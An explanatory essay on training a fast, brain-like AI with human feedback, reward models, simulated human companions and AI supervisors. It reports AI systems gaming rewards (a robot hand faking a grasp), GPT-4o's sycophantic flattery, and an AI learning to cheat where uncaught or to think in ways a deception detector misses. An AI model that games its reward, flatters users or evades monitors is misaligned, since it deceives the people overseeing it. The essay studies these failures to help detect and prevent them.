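Judges' verdicts can shape an AI even if it never learns of them. Developers who raise twenty AIs and keep the one with the best score are selecting for pleasing the judges, and rollback selects in the same way. If all twenty are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average, and developers may mistake a lucky score for good character.

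Developers should set some of the reviewers' verdicts aside for testing, and never use them to reward the AI, choose what visitors discuss or decide when to go back to a checkpoint. The test verdicts should come from different reviewers, judging scenes that nobody has reviewed before. If the same people review for both training and testing, an AI that has learned to satisfy them will also pass the test.

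Even these verdicts become less reliable if developers keep raising AIs until one passes. An AI with a fault rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of showing no visible fault in 3,000 randomly chosen minutes. If developers raise and test twenty such AIs, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To reduce that chance to 5%, reviewers would have to watch about 6,000 minutes of each AI's childhood, which would take 100 hours per AI instead of 50.

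## Extending human judgements with a learned reward model

Even thirty reviewers working around the clock can judge only a small part of what a fast AI does. At Byrnes's guess of ten thoughts a second, it would have about 4 billion thoughts in twenty years of sixteen-hour days. With a thousandfold speed-up, it would have 10,000 thoughts per second of clock time, too many for people to reward each one.

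Developers train a reward model on a limited number of human verdicts, and it then predicts what people would say about behaviour that nobody has watched. It runs on a computer, so it can keep up with the AI. Companies already train language models this way, so there is a good deal of evidence about how many verdicts a reward model needs and how it goes wrong, though all of it is indirect for brain-like AI.

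### From comparisons to scores

Developers begin by showing a reviewer two recordings, such as two versions of the same quarrel, and asking which behaviour she prefers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that it is much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

The reward model gives each recording a score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers recording A to recording B:

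P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

This is Xing's formula with the attention multiplier set to 1, so only the difference between the scores matters. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3.

Training adjusts the reward model to give the choices people made the highest probability it can. Suppose the model gives a 73% chance that the reviewer will prefer the recording in which the AI apologises. If she does, the model's error is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If she prefers the other recording, the error is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training changes the model more.

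The reward model can then score new behaviour as it happens. In a brain-like AI, the score would go to the Steering Subsystem, which could turn it into reward alongside drives such as curiosity. As the AI grows up, it will do things unlike anything in the first recordings, so reviewers have to keep comparing recent behaviour and developers have to keep updating the reward model.

Researchers had taught simple agents from human comparisons before, but Christiano and colleagues made the method work for much harder tasks. Their reviewers compared clips one to two seconds long, usually answering within five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well on eight tasks as robots trained on the true score. With 5,500 per game, the method improved play in most of seven Atari games, though in one of them it never got past the first level. It also taught a one-legged robot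 to do backflips, a task that had no scoring rule, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

An AI's character is more complicated than a backflip. For language tasks, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. If each comparison takes two minutes, 2,000 take about 67 hours. That is almost four times the 17.5 hours of live contact in the earlier example, but a small part of what thirty reviewers could do in a week.

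### Rare batches or frequent small ones

Reviewers could judge a large set of recordings once, or a few at a time throughout the upbringing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared four feedback schedules on a language model with 9 billion parameters. Each piece of feedback was a choice between two answers to the same prompt.

The offline method collected all the choices using answers from the original model, fitted a reward model to them, and then trained the language model. After every 25,600 choices, the periodic method retrained both models from their starting points on all the choices so far, then collected the next set using answers from the improved language model. The online method adjusted both models slightly after every 64 choices. The fourth method did the same, but also selected pairs of answers for which the reward model's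 prediction of people's preference was especially uncertain.

All three alternatives beat the offline method, and the uncertainty-guided method did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's result with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also expect a 1,000-fold gain, with a million choices matching the offline method's result with a billion. They extrapolated this figure by fitting curves to their results and extending the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they had collected.

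A simulator made all of these choices, using a reward model based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same simulator then scored how much each method had improved the language model, so the experiment measured how quickly a model can learn to score well with the simulator. If the simulator has faults that a person would notice, the most efficient method may also have been the quickest to exploit them.

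The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of timing, because the online method generated sixteen answers to each prompt and learned from the ones its reward model scored highest and lowest, which the offline method didn't do. Asghari and colleagues also had to stabilize the online method by adding a small positive amount to every training signal. Earlier online methods had improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse.

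Still, other evidence counts against collecting all the feedback at the start. When Christiano and colleagues did this with simulated judgements, the reward model captured only part of each task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally could go on forever.

Suppose reviewers make 20,000 comparisons, each taking two minutes, during a twenty-year upbringing. If developers update the reward model after every 64 comparisons, it gets 312 updates, or about one every 23 subjective days. At a speed-up of a thousand, that is one every 34 minutes of clock time. Four people working at once could just keep up. With the periodic schedule, the first update would need 25,600 comparisons, so the upbringing would end before it happened.

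Developers might also want more comparisons early on. Christiano and colleagues started with comparisons of clips from an untrained agent, then gradually asked for them less often. When training had run twice as long, people were answering about half as many questions per hour. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward model from the start and saved some judgements for later behaviour.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

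Some comparisons teach a reward model almost nothing. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The reward model learns very little from a choice between the answers "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", but a lot from one between "positive" and "Neutral".

To find useful pairs, they added 100 small networks to the reward model, each making its own prediction. For every prompt, the program generated all possible pairs from sixteen answers and selected for judgement the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most. Developers raising an AI could choose two of sixteen versions of a quarrel in the same way.

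Asking about pairs on which the networks disagree differs from asking about pairs that the reward model predicts will split people evenly. If all 100 networks give a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first option, they all predict that people will be divided, perhaps because the AI shared a cake in two almost identical ways. If half give 10% and half give 90%, a single human verdict will show that many of them are wrong.

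The simpler rule can still save many comparisons. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated judges ranking 100 items. Their best method ran a tournament and favoured pairs in which each item's predicted chance of winning was close to 50%. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the standard method, which used random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to do better. However, the simulation used fixed items, and an AI's behaviour will change.

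Another approach is to measure how well past comparisons cover a new one, much as Wei and colleagues' program did for prompts. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) represents the difference between two answers as a list of numbers, ψ. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(ψᵀ*V*⁻¹ψ), where *V* is the sum of ψψᵀ over all past comparisons, plus a small constant matrix. This uncertainty is large when the two answers differ in ways that people have rarely judged.

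Looking for uncertainty can also backfire. When Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which three reward models disagreed, the results on some tasks were worse than when they chose clips at random. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives one possible reason. Suppose an AI can play a game honestly or cheat in either of two ways, and the reward model doesn't know how either kind of cheating compares with honest play. A program that seeks out uncertainty may make the AI try both kinds of cheating and ask people which is better. Their answers don't show how either kind compares with honest play, so the program keeps asking about cheating.

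Li and Yan proved that one published method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck like this in an example with three options. The time it stays stuck grows exponentially with the ratio of the range of rewards to the weight that training gives to staying close to the original behaviour. If this ratio is 10, the method can stay stuck for about 11,000 rounds. To avoid this, Li and Yan compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous version. Developers raising an AI could do this by comparing its recent behaviour with that of an earlier checkpoint.

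### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want. If an AI trains against it hard enough, the AI finds behaviour that the model scores too highly. The AI's score keeps rising while the real quality of its behaviour stops improving and then falls, which is called overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues measured this by using a large reward model in place of people and treating its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models against the smaller ones and recorded how the true quality, *R*, changed as the language models' behaviour moved away from where it started. They measured this distance, *d*, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

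When the language model generated several answers and the reward model simply picked the best, the results fitted

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

When they used reinforcement learning, as developers would with a brain-like AI, the results fitted

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

In both formulas, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

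The table gives an illustrative curve for reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. It assumes the reward model's own score rises by 0.6 for each unit of distance. Gao and colleagues found that reward model scores eventually rose in roughly a straight line.

| Distance from the starting behaviour (*d*) | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.14 |
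| 7.4 | 4.4 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 15.0 | −1.09 |

The AI's behaviour is best at a distance of 7.4, and at 25 it is worse than before training began. Developers who looked only at the middle column would think the AI was steadily improving.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. If a larger reward model reduced β from 0.2 to 0.15 in this example, the peak would move from 7.4 to 20 and the best quality would double. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models didn't overoptimize more than smaller ones, but they warn that their results may not hold for AIs that, unlike the language models they trained, can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

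Random error in the reward model would slow improvement, but under simple assumptions it wouldn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because training pushes behaviour beyond anything in the comparisons. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are far too long. If the examples included only sincere apologies, it may score an AI highly for apologising forty times a day.

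More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

improvement ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

*M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of all answers that could suit a given prompt, and *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *d*². Data is limiting because *M* comparisons can cover at most 2*M* answers, so people have given no information about any others. The best of *n* random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above average. If every answer could suit every prompt, *n* can be as large as 2*M*, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

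Aouad and colleagues then trained real reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model making the choices. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best quality achieved, and one based on ln *M* explained 99.0%. The fits are too close to show which curve is right, but quality rises very slowly on both. When extra comparisons add so little, even a modest improvement in method can replace a very large number of them, so the tenfold saving reported by Asghari and colleagues could come from a modest improvement. Aouad and colleagues' limit applies to comparisons chosen in advance, so a method that chooses them during training might do better.

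### Repeating the feedback

Under simple assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts large gains from repeated rounds of feedback. If developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model in each of *k* equal rounds, the final quality is β*d* ln *k* higher than with a single round. In the example above, one round of distance 12 gives a quality of 1.24, while four rounds of distance 3 give 1.14 each, or 4.56 in total.

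In practice, the gains run out sooner. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of training on a small language model, with a larger reward model again standing in for people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The gap between the learned reward model's score and true quality narrowed, but most versions gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

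Wolf and colleagues also found that starting each round from the original language model worked most reliably. When they continued from the latest version, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model had improved. Starting from a blend of old and new versions led to steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst cases.

This is a problem for a single continuous childhood, in which the AI always continues from its latest version. The closest equivalent of the safer method would be to return to an early checkpoint with a better reward model and raise the AI again. At a speed-up of a thousand, four complete upbringings would take about a month if the AI were never slowed down for human contact, which may be practical. But each time, the AI would lose everything else it had learned since the checkpoint, and reviewers would have to judge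 the new childhood as well as the old one.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

A real product went wrong in a similar way on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

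The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the problem worse.

OpenAI had some warning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes testers who thought the model seemed slightly "off". But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the new version because trial users had liked it. The usual automatic tests hadn't found a problem either.

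This case isn't a clean measurement of overoptimization, because several changes contributed and the explanation comes from OpenAI itself. It also differs from the laboratory experiments in that the thumbs-ups came from real people who liked what they read. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Collecting more of the same feedback would have helped the reward model predict what people like immediately, but not what is good for them.

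A young AI could have the same problem if reviewers judge short clips. In a two-minute clip, an AI that tells a sad friend whatever he wants to hear may look kinder than one that gently disagrees with him. Developers could reduce this bias by also showing reviewers how the friend was doing a subjective month later. The developers would have less time to notice a mistake than OpenAI did, because at a speed-up of a thousand, three days is about eight years of childhood.

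### A little human feedback and a lot of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that AIs rely less on direct human judgements and learn mainly from what happens when they act, with rewards based on measurable results in the world. People would influence which results count. If a user wants to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the combination, so a small amount of human feedback could steer a great deal of learning.

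This would suit a sped-up childhood because the simulation can measure results without waiting for people. Developers might reward the AI when its companions are healthy, keep their friends and choose to play with it again. Setting the weights of ten such measures would probably take far fewer human comparisons than training a whole network. People could also change the weights when they saw a problem, which is how Silver and Sutton hope to prevent an AI from pursuing a badly chosen goal too far.

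The measures can still mislead. Companions may choose to play with the AI because it bribes or frightens them, and human feedback will correct this only if somebody notices. The experiments on overoptimization suggest that an AI will find such flaws in the measures if it trains for long enough, and this proposal calls for a lot of training.

Byrnes considers training a model on human ratings as a way around the speed problem, but rejects it because of a more basic objection to all rewards that depend only on visible behaviour. Developers can punish an AI only for the lies they catch, and he expects this to produce a more skilful liar.

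Suppose cheating at a game gains the AI 1 point of reward and getting caught loses it 5. If reviewers or the reward model catch it 30% of the time, cheating loses it half a point on average, so it learns to cheat less. But if it finds a method that they catch only 10% of the time, cheating gains it half a point on average. Raising the penalty to 20 points would make that method lose points too, but it would also increase how much the AI gains by hiding its cheating better.

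Such rewards might still teach a young AI to be honest. While it is clumsy at cheating, it may get caught nearly every time and come to dislike cheating before it can imagine how to hide it. Children whose parents punish only what they see often grow up honest. Byrnes would reply that children also have innate social drives. And a brain-like AI never stops learning, so if it later cheats without getting caught, the reward from winning will gradually weaken the old dislike. Early honesty would last only if something besides the risk of getting caught supported it.

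### Rewarding thoughts instead of behaviour

One alternative is to base rewards partly on what the AI is thinking, which is how Approval Reward works. A person who cheats in secret can feel ashamed just from imagining what a friend would think, so getting away with it doesn't remove the penalty. If programmers could give an AI a drive like this, it would cover the unseen acts that a reward based on behaviour misses.

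Developers could also train detectors for particular kinds of thought. Byrnes considers a "scorecard" that would rate each of the AI's thoughts for qualities such as honesty. Since people already know that honesty is good, a program could reward it automatically, at whatever speed the AI runs, and nobody would have to read the thoughts or grade the scorecards.

The difficult part is making the scorecard accurate. The simulation's records would help because they show what the AI has seen, so developers can tell when it says something it has reason to think is false. Developers could use these moments to train a detector for deceptive thoughts, then apply it when the records can't show whether the AI is being deceptive, such as when the AI makes a promise. But the AI's concepts will change as it grows up, so a detector that works when the AI is seven may fail when the AI is twelve.

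An AI could also learn to evade the detector. If deceptive thoughts are penalised only when the detector recognises them, training encourages the AI to think about deception in ways the detector misses. People do something similar when they tell themselves that their envy is a concern for fairness. Like any reward model, a detector is an approximation that the AI can overoptimize against.

To test whether an AI has become more honest or only learned to avoid detection, developers could train two detectors on different examples, using one for rewards and keeping the other only for checking. Suppose the first finds 90% fewer deceptive thoughts after a subjective year of training. If the second also finds 90% fewer, the AI has probably become more honest. If the second finds only 20% fewer, the AI has mostly learned to avoid the first. Both detectors might still have the same blind spot, so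 developers would also want to give the AI opportunities to cheat in situations where the simulation will reveal whether it did.

Rewards based on internal states therefore only partly address Byrnes's objection. They can make secret cheating unpleasant for the AI, which no reward based on behaviour can do if the cheating stays hidden. But developers would still be training the AI against an imperfect measure, and the measure's mistakes would be harder to see.

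### Signs of failure

The clearest warning sign is a growing difference between the reward model's scores and new human judgements. Developers can check for this by asking reviewers to compare the AI's recent behaviour with that of an earlier checkpoint, without telling them which is which.

In the illustrative table, the reward model's score rises from 4.4 to 7.2 as the distance grows from 7.4 to 12. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, they imply that people will prefer the newer behaviour about 94% of the time. But true quality has fallen slightly, so people will prefer it about 44% of the time. In twenty comparisons, developers would expect people to choose the newer behaviour about nineteen times, but people would choose it about nine times.

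The same test gives a warning before quality starts to fall. Between distances of 3 and 7.4, the AI is still improving, but people prefer the newer behaviour only 58% of the time, while the reward model predicts 93%. Four reviewers could make twenty two-minute comparisons in ten minutes, during which an AI running at a thousand times human speed would live through about a week.

Average scores can hide problems among the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with the distribution of true quality, and found that the two became more alike early in each round, then less alike as training continued. Reviewers should therefore check the highest-scoring scenes separately, because if an AI has found a flaw in the reward model, the scenes that exploit it will probably be among them.

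Developers can check for some signs of trouble without using human time. If they train several reward models and these begin to disagree about the AI's current behaviour, that behaviour has probably moved beyond what the human comparisons cover. A sudden jump in the AI's score, or a habit that keeps becoming more extreme, also deserves attention. But reward models trained on the same verdicts can agree and all be wrong.

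New human verdicts don't help if the behaviour fools the reviewers as well as the reward model. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball but learned only to look as if it were grasping it. The reward model and the people would both have rated that hand highly. For at least a few of the best-scoring scenes, reviewers should have the simulation's full record and plenty of time, and they should take seriously a vague feeling that something is wrong.

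When the gap starts to widen, developers should stop training the AI on the scores before they try to repair the reward model. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that a better reward model may not correct an AI that has already learned to exploit a worse one. Developers can most safely resume training from a checkpoint saved before the gap appeared.

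## Standing in for people with human models and AI supervisors

If an AI cheats at a game, a reward model can give it a low score but can't refuse to play with it again. A human model can, because it takes the place of the other player. It predicts what a person would do or say next, and a program then does or says it, so the AI has a partner that can argue with it, sulk and make up.

Developers would save the most time by using stand-ins for practice, which could otherwise add months to a week-long run. For example, they could record people playing and quarrelling with one another for twenty hours before the run, then fit a human model to the recordings. At a speed-up of a thousand, the AI could spend five subjective years with the model in under two days.

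People say about two and a half words a second, so if an AI is raised a thousand times faster than real time, a simulated friend would have to produce about 2,500 words a second. Large language models may be too slow for this, so developers might have to train smaller networks to copy them.

If the Approval Reward drive responds to anything that behaves like a person, a human model might trigger it. The AI would then care about the model's simulated opinion of it, and developers would need that opinion to match what real people would think.

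### Learning to cook with a model of a person

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. Both score for every soup, and they easily get in each other's way.

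For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people, each about 1,200 steps long. They used half the games, six to nine per kitchen, to train a partner model by behaviour cloning, or learning to predict a player's next move from the current situation. They used the other half to train a separate model that stood in for people in early tests. Even at one step a second, nine games would take only three hours.

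An agent then practised for millions of steps. In four of the kitchens, it started with a copy of itself as its partner, and the researchers gradually replaced the copy with the partner model. They did this because agents that began with a competent partner model often let it do all the cooking and never learned to play well. A young AI with a simulated parent that always helps might likewise leave the work to the parent and not learn to do it.

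Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. In three kitchens, the agents trained with the partner model scored higher than agents trained only with other agents, and in the other two they did about as well as the best of those agents. The partner model had imitated people poorly in two of the kitchens, which may explain some of the difference.

Agents that had practised only with themselves were rigid. In one kitchen they used a single pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the other pot. In another they walked round in only one direction and kept bumping into people coming the other way until the people gave way. The agents trained with the partner model could lead or follow.

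Carroll and colleagues left 41 games out of these results, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When those uncooperative games were included, the advantage over simple self-play, in which an agent practises with itself, fell just short of statistical significance. An AI will meet people who test it, and a model fitted only to cooperative behaviour won't prepare it for them. The partner model also never adapted to the agent, whereas the real players learned its habits as they played.

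### Does the partner have to be human?

The agents might have benefited from training with a more varied partner, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent across many different kitchens and seeing whether self-play then worked better.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, went further and used no human games. They trained a population of agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, saved versions at different levels of skill, and trained a new agent to work with all of them. When 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens it had never seen, it scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable. The study shows that training with varied partners and kitchens can produce an agent that works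 well with people, even without human data. It doesn't show whether human data would have improved the agent, because none of the other five had trained with a model of human players.

Even a varied set of practice partners can't show an AI a goal that none of them has. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose practice partners all made onion soup. When it met a player who wanted tomato soup, it ignored what the player was doing and added onions, producing a soup worth nothing. Simulated children might similarly teach an AI many ways of sharing a toy without showing it that some people want to be left alone.

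### Keeping self-play close to human behaviour

Developers could also let AIs grow up mainly with one another and penalise them for moving too far from human behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated cars. They first trained a small model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. A new driver then learned by sharing the road with copies of itself for the equivalent of about 63 years. It gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for crashing or leaving the road. Training minimised

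self-play loss + λ × *D*(imitation model ‖ new driver)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It grows when the new driver rarely does something that the imitation model would often do, and λ sets how much this matters.

The researchers tested the drivers among recordings of real traffic. Without human data, the self-trained driver caused a collision in 2.1% of tests. The rate fell to 0.7% with 30 minutes of data and 0.6% with three hours. A driver trained purely by imitation on the same 30 minutes caused collisions in 12.5% of tests, and one trained on 52 days of driving still did so in 1.6%. The human data also slowed the self-trained driver, which took an average of 64 steps to finish a trip instead of 38.

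Half an hour in 63 years is a far smaller share than seventeen and a half hours in twenty, which is encouraging. But the recorded cars couldn't react to the new driver, and the driver left the road slightly more often with the human data than without it. The human data also only had to supplement a clear measure of success, and nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a child is becoming kind.

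The same approach has worked with live opponents in Diplomacy, a board game in which players both cooperate and compete. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) entered two such agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Players could not send each other messages. The agents finished first and third in the ratings.

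Choosing λ means trading skill against similarity to people. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a Diplomacy program with a fairly strong penalty predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better. With a weaker penalty, it played better still but less like a person. Developers raising an AI would have to decide how human its conduct should stay once it can do better than people. A strong penalty would also discourage the AI from being kinder than people are.

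### How well models reproduce particular people

Games record what people do in a few situations. To build a stand-in for a particular person, such as an AI's mentor, developers would need to know much more about that person.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic interviewer to talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model was given each transcript and asked to answer survey questions as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and compares its predictions with people's own answers and with how consistently the same people answered two weeks later.

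| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, politics and other basic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A random fifth of the interview, about 24 minutes, was enough for 67.1%. Developers could hold interviews like these before the run.

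The interviews didn't help the model predict what people would do with real money at stake. In five economic games testing things like sharing and trust, the interview-based simulations were no more accurate than a guess of the average choice. Their choices were also closer to those that would earn the most money than the real participants' choices were. An AI learning about generosity from these simulations would get a distorted picture, even though they could describe their own values quite accurately.

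Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to predict behaviour directly with a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur improves predictions for new participants and new experiments. However, *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur contains no account of how people think and could probably fit any data with regular patterns. This matters if the AI does something unlike the experiments, because the model then has no theory of the person to predict from.

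Tests of "digital twins", language models set up to imitate particular people, have been more discouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. Models given only basic facts such as age and income scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. On a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20.

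The twins' average answers weren't very accurate either. Peng and colleagues calculated that these averages were about as far from the true human average as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. Developers who want to know what most people think of something the AI has done might do just as well to ask ten people at random.

A weak correlation also limits how many human answers the twins can replace. Statisticians can combine a few human answers with many predicted ones, using the human answers to measure the model's average error and correct for it. In the ideal case, this reduces the number of human answers needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.20, 96 human answers would give an estimate as precise as 100 would without the predictions, and with 0.90, 19 would be enough. Wang and colleagues stress that the correction can remove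 an average error but can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack. In their tests, small samples of human answers often brought no reliable gain.

Park and colleagues' better results may be partly due to the interviews, the newer model and the subject of the questions. Their interviews and survey both covered people's lives and social attitudes, while Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar things such as hiring algorithms. Peng and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for an upbringing, because a growing AI will keep putting its companions in situations that no interviewer asked about.

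Most of those companions wouldn't have to match anyone in particular, but they would have to differ from one another as much as real people do. Models fall short here too. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on basic facts about people had only 70% of the spread in those people's survey answers, though basing them on interviews and surveys together raised this to 87%. A village of such companions would have too few stubborn, eccentric or unusually generous people.

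### When the AI learns the stand-in's mistakes

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a stand-in once an AI has spent years looking for behaviour that the stand-in rewards. Suppose a simulated friend forgives one in every hundred things that a real friend wouldn't. If the AI tries a thousand things a real friend wouldn't forgive, the simulated friend will forgive about ten. Training rewards those ten, so they may become habits, and most of the AI's bad behaviour may then be the kind the stand-in misjudges. Reward models have the same weakness, which leads to overoptimization.

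In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots by having them talk to simulated users, then had 283 people compare the chatbots. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. The chatbot that practised with the first simulator earned higher and higher scores in training, but people preferred it to the original version only 51% of the time. They preferred the chatbot that practised with the simulator trained on real messages to the original 58% of the time.

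Using a larger language model as the role-player didn't help, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. Suh and colleagues also found an easy-to-check warning sign. The chatbot trained with the role-player did much worse when tested with the other simulator, whereas the chatbot trained with the realistic one did well with both. Developers could keep a few stand-ins out of the AI's childhood and use them only for testing.

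The mistakes also tend to go in one direction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people asking an automated service agent for help. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all the necessary details at once, showed little frustration and quietly changed their approach when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of real people measured against another scored 92.7. An AI raised with simulated people like these could conclude that people don't mind when it lets them down.

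Training a simulator on real messages doesn't guarantee that it will behave like a real person. One built in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' successful simulator scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. It was trained on people's chats with an AI rather than on conversations with customers trying to change a flight. Developers would need recordings of people in situations like those in the AI's childhood, including the unpleasant ones.

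Variety makes a stand-in harder to exploit. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent's performance got worse after training with a simulated user that replied in nearly the same way each time, but held up when the replies varied more. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated users also often agree with the AI's errors, and proposes training the simulator itself to behave more like people.

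An imperfect stand-in can still be useful. Carroll and colleagues' partner model predicted real players much less well than it predicted the test model, but agents that had practised with it still worked better with people. A stand-in's errors become more dangerous as the AI trains with it for longer, and as they more consistently favour the AI. Both conditions are likely when an AI lives with forgiving companions for twenty subjective years.

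### Supervisors that follow written principles

Someone also has to guide the AI when it goes wrong, and an AI supervisor could do this at computer speed. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, for example that answers should not be harmful. A language model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and is then trained to produce the improved version. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. A reward model is trained on these choices, which replace most of the human judgements about harm.

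Newer versions put more weight on explaining the principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trains models to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before they answer. In 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that gives reasons for the behaviour the company wants, and its models use the document to help produce and rank training examples.

For a brain-like AI, an AI supervisor could read the simulation's record of each subjective day and respond the same evening. It might ask why the AI had lied to a friend, then decide whether the lie broke a principle or was acceptable, such as a lie to keep a surprise party secret. People would spend their time developing the principles and checking how the supervisor applied them. They could start by discussing hard cases. An AI would draft principles from their answers and show what those principles imply in new cases,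 and people would correct the draft wherever they disagreed with the results.

A few dozen hours of discussion could then influence all 7,300 days of a childhood, and so could a misunderstanding. If the supervisor takes "be considerate" to mean "avoid upsetting anyone", the AI will receive the same bad advice every evening for twenty years. Models also tend to give generous ratings. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the language model GPT-5.1 rated the service agent higher than people did by 18% of the scale's length.

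### A tower of supervisors

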